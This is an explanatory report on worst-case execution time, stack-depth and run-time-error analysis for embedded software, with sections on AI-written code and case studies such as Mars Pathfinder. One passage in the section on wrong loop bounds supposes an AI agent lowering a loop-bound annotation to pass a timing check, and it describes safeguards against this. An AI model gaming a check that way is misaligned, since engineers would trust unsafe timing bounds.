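The analyzer looks for the values of E, T, F, S and X that maximise the total time:

10E + 3T + 12F + 90S + 5X

All five counts must be whole numbers of zero or more, and they must satisfy these constraints:

- E = 1 and X = 1, because the program starts once and ends once.
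- T = E + F + S, because the program reaches the loop test either from the entry block or after a pass through the loop.
- T = F + S + X, because each test leads to the fast body, the slow body or the exit.
- F + S ≤ 20, which is the loop bound.

This is an integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem with existing solvers. The solution is S = 20, F = 0 and T = 21, since the test runs once more than the body. The bound is 10 + (21 × 3) + (20 × 90) + 5 = 1,878 cycles.

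If tests never reach the slow body, the longest time they can measure is 10 + 63 + (20 × 12) + 5 = 318 cycles. But the bound of 1,878 cycles may be far too high. If the slow body handles an event that can happen at most once in each run of the task, the engineer can add the constraint S ≤ 1. The worst case is then one slow pass and 19 fast ones, and the bound falls to 10 + 63 + 90 + (19 × 12) + 5 = 396 cycles. This is still higher than the 382 cycles an engineer would get by adding a 20% safety margin to the longest measured time.

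Large integer programs can take a long time to solve, and engineers in other fields often accept an approximate solution. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that this is not acceptable in timing analysis, because a solution below the maximum would be an unsafe estimate of the WCET.

An older method, the timing schema, follows the structure of the source code. It adds the times of consecutive statements, takes the slower side of each branch and multiplies the time of each loop body by its loop bound. In this example it also gives 1,878, but it has no general way to include a fact such as S ≤ 1. It needs much less memory, however. *WASM-WCET* (Seidler, Michelis and colleagues) uses it on industrial controllers, so that a device can compute a bound for a software update and reject the update if it would break the device's timing. The analysis takes less than 27 milliseconds on a microcontroller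 with 128 KiB of memory.

### Bounds and measurements on two microcontrollers

*LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) presents an open-source analyzer for two inexpensive microcontrollers, the ESP32-C6 and the MSP430FR5994. Anyone who buys one of these boards can compare the analyzer's bounds with measurements.

LLTA runs inside a compiler, so it starts with the compiler's control-flow graph. It then reads the executable to find the addresses of the instructions and to add library code that the compiler did not process. It takes loop bounds from the compiler's analysis where it can and from the programmer's annotations elsewhere. If it cannot analyse part of the program, it either reports no bound or marks the bound as unsound.

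The tool also needs a time for each instruction. Hölscher and colleagues measured these times on the ESP32-C6 with the chip's cycle counter, running chains of 100 instructions in which each depended on the one before. LLTA counts 1 cycle for an addition, 3 for a load from the main on-chip memory, 10 for a division and 347 for a cache miss. It assumes a miss unless must analysis proves a hit. It ignores the overlap between instructions in the pipeline, which Hölscher and colleagues say can only raise the bound on this chip.

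They compared the bounds with measurements of 37 small benchmark programs. Each program ran five times on its one built-in input, and they recorded the longest run. These are some of the results for the ESP32-C6:

| Program | Measured cycles | Computed bound | Bound ÷ measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| jfdctint (image compression step) | 2,288 | 2,590 | 1.1 |
| matmult (matrix multiplication) | 99,815 | 143,211 | 1.4 |
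| bs (binary search) | 99 | 162 | 1.6 |
| insertsort (sorting) | 562 | 1,666 | 3.0 |
| select (finding a number by its rank) | 2,433 | 596,399 | 245 |

LLTA reported 36 of the 37 bounds on this chip as sound, and all 36 were higher than the measured times. The median bound was slightly more than twice the measured time, and four bounds were more than 40 times the measured time.

The bound for select is 245 times the execution time that Hölscher and colleagues measured, but it may be a much smaller multiple of the true WCET, because another input might make the program run much longer. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to such inputs and how much to pessimism in the analysis. For the same reason, the absence of measurements above a sound bound is only modest evidence that the bounds are safe.

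On the MSP430, LLTA warned that eight of its bounds were unsound because the programs used library routines it could not analyse. In five of those cases the measured time was higher than the bound, and for select it was about 1,800 times the bound. Without the warnings, engineers could have mistaken these dangerously low estimates for safe bounds.

### The industrial analyzer aiT

LLTA is meant for teaching and research, and Hölscher and colleagues do not guarantee its bounds. The best-known industrial tool is aiT, which the German company AbsInt developed closely with Airbus. AbsInt says that Airbus has used aiT for twenty years to check the timing of critical avionics software, including the flight control software of the A380. aiT follows the steps described above and has a separate version for each supported processor.

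*Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program* (Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues, 2005) explains why Airbus changed its method. Its engineers used to measure short pieces of code, each from the worst starting state they could set up, and add up the times. This worked on older processors, where an instruction always took about the same time. On the newer PowerPC MPC755, the worst starting state was much harder to find, and the sums were too high to be useful.

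AbsInt publishes a table of how far aiT overestimates the WCET, in which the entry for Airbus is "<25%". Souyris and colleagues, one of whom worked for AbsInt, report that the bounds for one avionics program were typically about 25% above the measured times. The true WCET lies between the measured time and the bound, so the overestimate is probably smaller than 25%. For a second program, with many more loops and branches, the bounds were about 50% above the measurements, but AbsInt's table omits this result. Souyris and colleagues think part of the larger gap arose because they could not create conditions close enough to the worst case when they measured the program.

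Other figures in the table need similar care. AbsInt credits its Volvo figures, 16% for aiT and 212% for Volvo's own method, to a master's thesis, Sehlberg's *Static WCET Analysis of Task-Oriented Code for Construction Vehicles* (2005). These percentages are also relative to measured times. For a 2018 study of four programs, the table gives 4–15%, while AbsInt's text gives an average of 9.75% in the tool's high-precision mode and 28% in its low-precision mode. These results are still much closer to the measurements than many of LLTA's, but the two tools analysed different programs on different processors, so the figures do not show how much better aiT is.

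Computing these bounds also took work by engineers. For example, one avionics program looked up sines and cosines in a table, at a position calculated from a floating-point number. aiT does not track floating-point numbers, so engineers had to write annotations stating which addresses the program could read. The lookup appeared in so many places that Airbus wrote another program to generate the annotations.

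### What changes when AI writes the code

Because aiT analyzes the executable, it computes the same bound for programs that compile to the same machine code, whether a language model or a human engineer wrote them. The evidence for the bound is equally strong in both cases, which is not true of methods that rely on trust in the programmer.

Seidler and colleagues apply this idea to software updates from outside the manufacturer. They propose that the manufacturer treat any input it cannot verify independently as untrusted, and that the device run the timing check itself so that nobody can skip it. A company could handle AI-written code the same way and refuse to install any version for which the analyzer cannot compute an acceptable bound.

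Whether the analyzer can compute a bound depends on how the code is written. Recursion, indirect calls and loops whose iteration count depends on data can each prevent it from finding one. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes CrossCheck, a compiler plugin that derives loop bounds from C and C++ source code. The plugin counts abstract units of work, not time, so it covers only part of a WCET analysis. On 29 small programs from a benchmark collection for WCET research, it bounded 142 of 220 loops without annotations when it took account of how each program calls its functions.

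Dall'Olio also examined the 87 loops for which the plugin found no bound that held for every call. In 55 of them, a variable in the loop test had no known range, for example because the program read it from memory. Another 27 had tests that did not depend on an integer variable the plugin could track. Of these, 17 used a floating-point counter or one that could change outside the program's control, and 10 depended on the data, as in a string comparison.

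The plugin could bound 10 of the 29 complete programs, and 23 after a script added 84 loop bounds from the benchmark's annotations. Five of the other six contained recursive functions. In ROSACE, a flight-control case study, the plugin bounded most of the control tasks but could not analyse the scheduler loop, because the loop called the tasks through function pointers.

Missing information about inputs can matter more than the algorithm. The plugin could bound only 161 of the 786 functions in a signal-processing library for Arm microcontrollers. When Dall'Olio assumed that every integer input without a stated range lay between 1 and 1,024, it could bound 616. Teams that use language models to write real-time code could therefore ask for a stated and enforced range on every input that controls a loop. Each range must hold in the real system, because the bound isn't guaranteed for inputs outside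 it.

The Airbus program shows that machine-written code can be easy to analyse. A generator built it from diagrams using a small set of standard pieces, so an annotation described once could be applied to every copy of a piece. A language model may write the same operation differently each time, which would make annotation harder to automate unless the team restricts the model to approved patterns.

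### Wrong loop bounds

When an analyzer cannot find a loop bound, an engineer usually supplies one as an annotation. In *Evaluation of Automatic Flow Analysis for WCET Calculation*, a study of code from Volvo construction vehicles, Barkah, Ermedahl and colleagues describe providing such information by hand as laborious and error-prone. The analyzer reports a missing annotation, but it may accept one that is too low and compute an execution-time bound that is too low as well.

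If someone enters a loop bound of 19 in the earlier example when the loop can repeat 20 times, the computed bound falls from 1,878 to 1,785 cycles, and a run in which every pass is slow exceeds it by 93 cycles. The printed result looks the same as a correct one, and functional tests still pass because an annotation does not change what the program does. The constraint S ≤ 1 is just as risky. If the rare event can happen twice, a run can take 474 cycles, while the analyzer reports 396.

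Such errors exist even in programs that researchers use to test WCET tools. Dall'Olio compared the published loop bounds with how many times the loops repeated in actual runs. Of the 208 loops that ran, two repeated once more than their annotations allowed. In both cases the program left the loop from the middle, and the annotation seems to count only the passes that returned to the top. Automatic tools make the same kind of mistake. One, called oRange, reported at most one repetition for a loop that ran twice.

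A loop bound can also be right for one build of a program and wrong for another. In software from a satellite instrument, two loops ran once for each byte of a data structure. The structure took up 120 bytes on the computer Dall'Olio analysed the code for, but 124 in the build that the published annotations described, so reusing the bound of 120 for that build would be unsafe.

Compilers cause further trouble because they rearrange loops to make programs faster. In *Modern LLVM-based Compiler Autotuning for WCET Optimization*, Magnani, Baroffio and colleagues report that the LLVM compiler applies 201 transformations at a common optimisation setting. They found that some of these could erase loop-bound annotations. To prevent this, they attached copies of the annotations to every instruction in a loop. CrossCheck can export its loop bounds to aiT, but the two tools number loops differently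 if the compiler has reordered, unrolled or merged them, so the user has to check that each bound still belongs to the right loop. In *Complete, High-Assurance Determination of Loop Bounds and Infeasible Paths for WCET Analysis*, Sewell, Kam and Heiser therefore seek bounds that hold for the executable itself.

A language model could also supply annotations or write the tool that derives them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the CrossCheck plugin in November 2026. For many functions, the plugin also produces a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small separate program can check. In one large test on randomly generated code, the plugin bounded 863 loops, and none exceeded its bound in 1.23 million runs.

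The plugin nevertheless contained an error that made it certify a wrong bound. In C, a program initializes a "static" local variable only once, and the variable keeps its value between calls. The plugin treated the variable as if each call reset it, so a loop that grew longer with every call could receive a fixed bound. The checker accepted the certificate because the reasoning was valid for the program described in the certificate, which differed from the one in the source file. Somebody found the error by reading the plugin's code, and Dall'Olio corrected it. An optional second check, which compares the certificate with a separate description of the source, would have rejected the certificate.

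The safest way to use a language model here is to let it propose a bound and have a sound tool prove or reject it. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* uses this approach to prove that programs eventually stop. Any valid bound is enough for that proof, but a WCET analysis needs one that is also close to the true maximum.

Models can also help engineers look for slow inputs. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to describe the conditions under which a program does the most work. Engineers can test such a suggestion by running the program on a matching input, but they cannot confirm a loop bound this way, because an untested input could still make the loop exceed it.

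An AI agent that has to satisfy a timing check might lower a loop-bound annotation instead of making the code faster. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the annotations where the agent cannot edit them and by requiring a proof or an independent review of every bound that the analyzer did not derive. CrossCheck lists every annotation it accepted without verification and does not certify any function whose bound depends on one.

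### Errors in the hardware model

Even with correct loop bounds, the result is only as reliable as the processor model. Hölscher and colleagues warn that LLTA cannot detect an error in its own timing model, and that such an error "propagates silently into every bound computed with it". They do not claim that their models are correct.

The ESP32-C6's cache discards the block that entered first, even if that block has been used again since. If an analyzer models the cache as discarding the least recently used block instead, it could count an access as a certain hit when it is a miss, which takes 347 cycles on the ESP32-C6. If the access is inside a loop, the error could recur on every pass. The MSP430's manufacturer does not document how its instruction cache works. Hölscher and colleagues worked out a rule from measurements, but LLTA does not rely on it by default.

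Wilhelm and colleagues point out that comparing a model's predictions with measurements can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none.

Feuilletin and colleagues study processors that a tool generates from a high-level description, and they extract the timing model from that same description instead of building it by hand. In their tests on a RISC-V processor, the bounds were as tight as those from a handmade model. The approach requires access to the processor's design, so it does not help engineers who buy finished chips whose designs are secret.

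### The cost of pessimism

A bound that is safe but far too high also causes problems. The bound for select on the ESP32-C6 is about 3.7 milliseconds at 160 MHz, while the measured run took about 15 microseconds. If the task had to run every 5 milliseconds, an engineer who relied on the bound would reserve about 75% of the processor for it, while the measured run would use 0.3%. A schedulability analysis could then reject a set of tasks that would always meet their deadlines, and the manufacturer might have to buy a faster processor or remove features.

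More precise information can lower the bound, as the constraint S ≤ 1 did in the example. *Model Checking of Cache for WCET Analysis Refinement* re-examines the cache accesses that the usual analysis leaves as unknown, using a model checker, a tool that searches systematically through the possible states. Seidler and colleagues reduced overestimation by up to 98% by adapting their cost model to each program when the device loads it. Extra precision usually takes more computing time. For its second avionics program, Airbus needed an average of 12 hours to analyse each of 256 tasks on 2005 computers, although it could divide the tasks among many machines.

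Rewriting the code can also help. Hölscher and colleagues suggest that students revise their C programs until LLTA reports a safe bound, and an AI agent with access to the analyzer could do the same. Magnani and colleagues leave the source unchanged and search for the compiler transformations that give the lowest bound for each function. They found that the standard optimisation settings were not the best choice, because they aim to reduce average time and can slow rare paths.

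Some systems do not need a guaranteed bound for every task. Souyris (2010) says engineers can estimate WCET in other ways for avionics software that is much less affected by rare delays than Airbus's most time-critical programs. For processors too unpredictable for purely static analysis, AbsInt sells a hybrid tool that combines its path analysis with timings recorded on the real hardware, so the estimates depend on which runs the engineers recorded.

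## How static analysis bounds memory use and rules out run-time errors

A bound on execution time holds only while the program runs as its code specifies. A stack that grows into neighbouring memory, or a write past the end of an array, can overwrite data or return addresses. The program can then behave in ways that the timing analysis did not cover. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the stack is large enough and that such errors cannot happen. Static analysis can provide this evidence for programs that follow certain restrictions.

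### Calculating the deepest stack

Each function in progress occupies a block of the stack, called its frame. To find how much stack a program needs, an analyzer builds a call graph, which links each function to the functions it can call, and finds the path with the largest total frame size. *Eliminating Stack Overflow by Abstract Interpretation* (Regehr, Reid and Webb, 2005) does this on the executable, as most timing analyzers do, because the compiler's choices also affect stack depth.

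Consider a controller with a 1,200-byte stack and two call chains:

| Call chain | Frames (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual: main → control → filter | 64 + 128 + 256 | 448 |
| After a fault: main → control → report fault → format message | 64 + 128 + 320 + 512 | 1,024 |

Interrupts add to these totals, because an interrupt handler puts its frames on top of those already on the stack. Suppose the timer's handler needs 96 bytes and the network's handler needs 160. In testing, the program follows its usual call chain and a timer interrupt arrives at the deepest point, so the stack reaches 448 + 96 = 544 bytes, less than half of what is available. But if a network interrupt arrives during the timer's handler while the program is reporting a fault, the stack needs 1,024 + 96 + 160 = 1,280 bytes, which is 80 more than are available.

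A test that triggers the fault could still miss the overflow. The error-handling chain fits in the stack on its own or with either interrupt handler alone, since the larger handler brings the total to 1,184 bytes. The stack overflows only if one handler interrupts the other while the chain is near its deepest point.

If handlers could not interrupt each other, the bound would be the main program's depth plus the largest handler, or 1,184 bytes. The program would then fit, but a timer interrupt might have to wait for the network's handler to finish, and the schedulability analysis would have to include that delay. Many real programs allow some interrupts in some places and not in others. Regehr and colleagues handle this with a second graph, which shows which handlers can interrupt which. The worst-case depth D of a handler i, or of the main program, is:

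D(i) = max( d(i), maxⱼ [ d(i, j) + D(j) ] )

- d(i) is the most stack that i uses by itself.
- d(i, j) is the most stack that i uses at any point where handler j can interrupt it.
- maxⱼ means the largest value over all handlers j that can interrupt i.

Suppose the function that formats the message in the example runs with interrupts switched off. An interrupt can then arrive at a stack depth of at most 64 + 128 + 320 = 512 bytes, and both handlers together add 256 bytes, for a total of 768. The error-handling chain alone uses more than this, so the bound falls to the depth of that chain, 1,024 bytes.

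Regehr and colleagues tried their tool on 75 programs for small 8-bit microcontrollers. It bounded the memory use of 71 and failed on the other four because of indirect jumps. The bounds were on average 19% lower than the simple sum of memory use for the main program and every interrupt handler. In simulations, single handlers often reached their bounds exactly, but whole programs rarely came near theirs because the necessary interrupts seldom coincided.

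Regehr and colleagues illustrate this with a main program that spends 100 microseconds of every second at its greatest stack depth. A timer interrupt arrives 100 times a second and a network interrupt up to 10 times a second, and each handler also spends 100 microseconds at its greatest depth. All three coincide for about a billionth of the time. Each overlap lasts about 100 microseconds, so the worst case would occur roughly once a day. Regehr and colleagues conclude that it occurs once every 32 years, but that is how long the overlaps take to add up to a full second. Even at once a day, an hour of testing would probably miss the worst case, but in a fleet of 10,000 devices it would occur about every ten seconds.

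Commercial tools make similar calculations. Airbus and Daimler use AbsInt's StackAnalyzer, according to the company's *Stack overflow is a thing of the past*. According to AdaCore's *The GNATstack Tool*, GNATstack gives accurate bounds if the program has no recursion, indirect calls or local variables of varying size, and if the tool has stack data for every library function. Otherwise, the user has to supply the missing facts by hand.

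### Why critical code avoids recursion and the heap

A recursive function calls itself, directly or through other functions. This creates a cycle in the call graph, so the longest path is unbounded unless somebody limits the number of repeated calls. Regehr and colleagues ask developers to state that limit, but as with a hand-written loop bound, a limit that is too low makes the result too low. They cite a survey of more than 300,000 lines of embedded C code that found only 14 cases of recursion, so a ban would require little change from most embedded programmers.

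Heap memory is harder to bound than stack memory because it can fragment. If a program fills a 1,000-byte heap with ten 100-byte blocks and then releases every second block, 500 bytes are free, but a request for 200 bytes fails because no two free blocks are adjacent. Granting the request would bring the program's total use to only 700 bytes, so a proof that it never needs more than 1,000 bytes at once does not guarantee that every request succeeds. The analysis would also have to cover the order and size of the requests and where the allocator places each block. A stack does not fragment this way because functions release their frames in the reverse order of allocation.

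Hard real-time programs usually reserve all their memory at start-up. If there is too little, the device fails at power-on rather than months later. A program that needs temporary storage can reserve a pool of equal-sized blocks, so any free block fits any request.

Holzmann's *Power of Ten* (2006), a set of ten rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), turns these habits into requirements that tools can check. The rules ban heap allocation after initialization, which leaves the stack as the only memory that can still grow. They also ban recursion, so a tool can bound the stack's size. Every loop that is meant to end must have a limit that a tool can prove. If a loop follows a linked list of unknown length, the programmer can count its iterations and report an error when the count exceeds a set limit. The rules also forbid function pointers, because they can prevent a tool from proving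 that a program has no recursion.

JPL (2009) included most of these rules in its C coding standard for flight software. A project needs approval from a team of outside experts to break a binding rule. The standard also calls for a safety margin beyond each task's stack, filled with an unusual bit pattern. A monitoring task checks this pattern regularly, which can reveal an overflow only after it has happened.

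The standard's other main source was MISRA C, a set of guidelines first written for embedded software in cars and now common in safety-critical work. C allows many constructs that are easy to misuse or whose effect depends on the compiler. MISRA C defines a more predictable subset of the language, and its 2004 edition also prohibits recursion and heap allocation. A program can follow the guidelines and still overflow its stack, so a count of MISRA violations in AI-written code is a poor guide to whether the code fits in memory. The guidelines help with memory and timing mainly by making the code easier for other tools to analyse.

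Compilers can enforce some of these restrictions. The CrossCheck plugin that Dall'Olio describes rejects a function marked as real-time if the function, or anything it calls, allocates heap memory. It rejected one test program that allocated heap memory through a library container. A reviewer could easily miss such an allocation because it does not appear in the program's own source code.

### Ruling out a bad array access

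Stack analysis often assumes that the program does not corrupt its own stack. Regehr and colleagues assume that no stray write changes a return address, because their tool could not otherwise produce useful bounds. Showing that a program makes no such writes requires a different analysis, which looks for run-time errors such as out-of-bounds array accesses, division by zero and arithmetic overflow.

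The ranges that a timing analyzer computes to find loop bounds can serve this purpose too. This kind of abstract interpretation is called interval analysis. The following fragment stores one byte of a message in a 10-byte buffer, after a header:

```c
unsigned char buf[10];    /* valid positions: 0 to 9 */
int room = 10 - h;        /* header length h: 1 to 4 */
if (k <= room)            /* byte number k: 0 to 9 */
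    buf[h + k] = b;
```

Interval analysis finds that `room` lies between 6 and 9, so the condition allows any `k` from 0 to 9. The position `h + k` then lies between 1 and 13. The buffer ends at position 9, so the analyzer raises an alarm. This is a true alarm, because the program writes to position 10 when `h` is 4 and `k` is 6. Tests with shorter messages would not reveal the error.

Changing `<=` to `<` corrects the error. The position can then never exceed 9, but interval analysis still raises a false alarm. It computes that `k` lies between 0 and 8 and `h + k` between 1 and 12. Because it keeps a separate range for each variable, it allows for `h` being 4 while `k` is 8, although the condition rules that out.

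A finer abstraction, called octagons, also tracks limits on the sum or difference of two variables. It records that `h + room` equals 10 and that `k` is at most `room - 1`. So `h + k` is at most 9, and the analyzer no longer raises the alarm.

| Condition | Highest position according to intervals | Highest position according to octagons | True highest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| `k <= room` (wrong) | 13 | 10 | 10 |
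| `k < room` (right) | 12 | 9 | 9 |

An analysis using octagons can distinguish the two versions here, but it needs more time and memory than one using intervals. Octagons also cannot express every useful relation, so some false alarms remain in larger programs.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control software

École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* explains that even a 1% rate of false alarms is a problem, because a program with 100,000 operations that could fail would produce 1,000 of them. Engineers would have to examine each one, and could mistake a real error for another false alarm.

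To avoid this, researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001, a sound analyzer for C programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. In November 2003 it analyzed the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software and proved that they contained no run-time errors. The analysis raised no false alarms and took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. The researchers then extended Astrée to the A380, whose software Airbus analyzed at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. Cousot (2007), one of Astrée's creators, put the A380's primary flight-control software at a million lines.

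The École Normale Supérieure describes the A340 proof as completely automatic, which is true of the analysis but not of preparing the tool. Delmas and Souyris report that when Airbus introduced Astrée, researchers first had to specialize it for a family of programs, and users then tuned it for each program. Digital filters, for example, need specialized treatment because a filter feeds its earlier outputs into its next calculation, so a simple interval on its output can keep widening until the analyzer can no longer rule out an overflow. Astrée includes an abstraction designed for filters, and in one published example it shows that the output always stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

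AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009 and lists Airbus and the German car supplier Helbako among its users. It also reports that in 2008 the tool found no run-time errors in a C version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft. *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer*, a page by the reseller INDES, adds that Bosch Automotive Steering replaced an older tool with Astrée. AbsInt and INDES have an interest in selling the product, but the users they name suggest that its use has spread beyond Airbus.

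Concurrent programs have been harder to analyze. *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR, describes AstréeA, an extension of Astrée for such programs. After four years of work, AstréeA could analyze 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, but it still raised many alarms.

Language models may be able to do some of the work of removing false alarms, but they can also discard real bugs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision on which warnings to discard, it discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method.

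A language model and human reviewers both dismissed a warning about a bug in a driver. The driver rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to limit a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The value is a 64-bit number, and certain negative values pass the check but become 17 when the program copies them into a 32-bit variable. The loop then writes past the end of the array.

Li and colleagues instead have the model write a small C program that sets up the relevant part of the driver. They then use Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyzer, rather than the model to decide which alarms to dismiss. Across four models, this removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms without dismissing any real bugs. The model's program could still leave out the input that causes the error. Li and colleagues check for common mistakes of this kind but do not prove that there are none.

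### What a warning-free report means

When a sound analyzer finishes without an alarm, the errors it covers cannot occur as long as its assumptions hold. Many widely used checkers do not provide this guarantee. They search the code or its data flow for patterns that often indicate a bug, which makes them fast and useful, but they can miss any bug that does not match their rules.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested three popular tools on 20,000 versions of C and C++ programs, half with a known security vulnerability and half with the vulnerability fixed. It counted a version as flagged if the tool gave any warning in the files the fix changed.

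| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (2026 release) | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer (2024 release) | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

All three tools gave no warning for more than half of the vulnerable versions. CodeQL and Semgrep also flagged the fixed versions slightly more often than the vulnerable ones, so their warnings often had little to do with the known vulnerability. Some warnings on fixed versions may concern other real bugs, which would make the tools look worse than they are. In 79% of cases, Semgrep reported a successful run even though its log recorded a timeout or code it could not read. A clean result can therefore mean that the tool never examined the relevant code.

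*Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) cites a study in which six C analyzers each missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities.

Static checkers can also miss errors in AI-written code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran Cppcheck and Clang Static Analyzer on 87 C files written by language models, and neither checker reported a vulnerability. Their own tool reported vulnerabilities in 80 of the files. That number may be too high, because they founded the company that makes the tool and its findings include suspicious patterns that it had not proved to be errors. But when they tested four of the reported memory errors by running the code under a tool that detects invalid memory use, all four produced faults.

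In a typical example, a program requests memory for `n` four-byte integers without checking the size of `n`. If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes, but 32-bit arithmetic wraps this number round to 4. The program receives room for one integer and may then try to store more than a billion. A sound analyzer that covers memory accesses must raise an alarm about those writes unless it can show that `n` is always small enough.

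Switching to a sound analyzer is not always possible. Much of the open-source code in Tang and colleagues' study probably uses the heap freely, which Astrée does not accept. Embedded developers can switch more easily because their coding rules already exclude much of what such tools cannot handle.

### Turning Scania's coding rules into contracts

A module can be free of run-time errors and return the right outputs but still disrupt the software around it by calling a function that belongs to another module. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, address this problem for the truck maker Scania. They wrote 17 rules based on Scania's coding standards and on faults in earlier AI-generated code. Eleven concern control flow. For example, they limit which outside functions a module may call and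 ban function pointers. The other six concern data flow, including rules that a module must keep its global variables private and must not read one before giving it a value.

Some of the rules depend on the module, so engineers write a short contract for each module. The contract lists the functions the module must provide, the outside functions it may call, and the order in which calls must occur. A warning module, for instance, must create its warning signal before switching it on. The tool VerNFR then checks the C code against the contract. Amilon and colleagues treat the contract as trusted and the code as untrusted, whether a subcontractor, a junior engineer or a language model wrote it.

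Amilon and colleagues tried VerNFR on two safety-critical modules that a scheduler runs every 10 milliseconds. One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and the other blocks the gearbox when the engine could overspeed. The versions written by Scania's engineers passed VerNFR's checks and formal verification of their outputs. Cppcheck reported six MISRA violations in the gearbox module, which Amilon and colleagues attribute to Scania's own adaptations of the guidelines.

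Amilon and colleagues also report six versions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. All six passed VerNFR's checks, although the prompts did not include the 17 rules. The prover also verified the outputs of the three gearbox versions, but it ran out of time after ten minutes on the three steering-fluid versions, so those were neither proved correct nor shown to be wrong.

Six selected runs on two small modules are too few to show how often a model would follow the rules. VerNFR checks only 12 of the 17 rules. It does not yet check the order of calls, which Amilon and colleagues expect to be the hardest rule to automate. It also does not check the ban on pointer arithmetic, because Frama-C, the platform it runs on, converts ordinary array accesses into pointer arithmetic before VerNFR analyses them.

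Specifying and verifying each module took about two weeks, but only about a day of this went into the contract, and the rest into specifying the outputs. Amilon and colleagues could copy the list of permitted calls from existing code, which would not be possible for a new module.

The contracts set no limit on time or memory, so a module that passes could still miss its 10-millisecond deadline or overflow its stack. But they make time and memory use easier to check, because they ban function pointers and list every permitted outside call. An analyzer can therefore build the module's call graph without guesswork and, for code outside the module, needs only the stack use and execution time of the listed functions.

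## Timing and resource failures in systems that had passed their tests

Timing and memory faults have also reached real systems after extensive testing. Three well-documented cases, all in code written by people, involve a Mars lander, an airliner's electrical system and a family car's throttle. Engineers agree on what went wrong in the first two, but experts still dispute whether the faults in the third caused any accidents.

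### Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997, and its computer soon began to reset itself, cutting short the day's work each time. Reeves (1997), who led the JPL team that wrote the flight software, describes the cause in *What really happened on Mars?*

A single processor controlled the spacecraft and exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second, so each cycle lasted 125 milliseconds. Three of its tasks were involved in the failure:

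| Task | Priority | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Highest, apart from one operating-system task | Sets up the data transfers for the next cycle |
| Distributor | Third highest | Passes on the data from the current cycle |
| Weather task | Low | Collects weather readings |

The distributor had a hard deadline to finish before the scheduler started. If the scheduler detected that the distributor had not finished, the software reset the computer.

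The distributor and the weather task shared a lock, which allows only one task at a time to use a piece of data. The resets happened in five steps:

1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The distributor woke up with new weather data to deliver and had to wait for the lock.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, because they outranked the weather task.
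5. The scheduler woke up, found the distributor unfinished and triggered a reset.

This is called priority inversion, because a high-priority task waits for medium-priority tasks that it should be able to interrupt. The remedy is priority inheritance. As Jones explains in an earlier, second-hand account, this would have given the weather task the distributor's high priority while the distributor waited for the lock, so the medium-priority tasks could not have interrupted the weather task.

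The fuller response-time equation adds a term for such waits, B, the longest time that lower-priority tasks can hold up a task. Suppose the distributor needs 20 milliseconds of processor time and must finish within 60. The weather task needs 1 more millisecond before it can release the lock, and the medium-priority tasks have 70 milliseconds of work to do. Without priority inheritance, B is 71 milliseconds and the distributor finishes after 91, missing its deadline. With inheritance, B is 1 millisecond and the distributor finishes after 21.

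Without inheritance, the delay depends on how busy the medium-priority tasks are, which is why the tests before launch missed the problem. According to Reeves, it could appear only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. The team had tested the highest data rates it expected, but the actual rates from the surface were higher. Engineers saw the problem once before landing but could not reproduce it. They put the entry and landing software first, partly because they knew the spacecraft could recover from a reset.

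An analyst could have found the fault by calculating B, but only if they knew the lock existed. The lock was inside a function of the operating system, which JPL had bought from Wind River. Wind River had left priority inheritance off by default to make the function faster, and had not documented the setting that turned it on. JPL's engineers had protected other locks in the flight software against priority inversion, but of this one Reeves writes, "We just missed it." Neither exact WCETs for every task nor a line-by-line review of the application code would have revealed the problem, whether a person or an AI had written the code.

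The evidence for this diagnosis is very strong. Engineers ran the same activities repeatedly on the ground and reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours. A recording tool that they had deliberately left in the flight software showed the sequence of events, and turning on priority inheritance corrected the problem. Reeves gives the same explanation in the 1999 article *Priority Inversion*.

The repair needed its own analysis because the setting affected every lock of that type. Wind River concluded that the function would behave as before as long as only one task waited on each data channel, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL then tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

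### The Boeing 787's generator control units

In May 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. The order (Federal Register, 2015) concerns a software counter in each of the units that control the aircraft's generators. The counter overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units started up together, they all enter this mode together, and the aircraft loses all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned that the pilots could lose control of the aircraft, and it put the order into force without the usual public comment period.

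The FAA gives neither the size of the counter nor the unit of time it counts. But 248 days is almost exactly how long a signed 32-bit counter lasts if it counts hundredths of a second:

- The largest number it can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647.
- That many hundredths of a second is 21,474,836.47 seconds.
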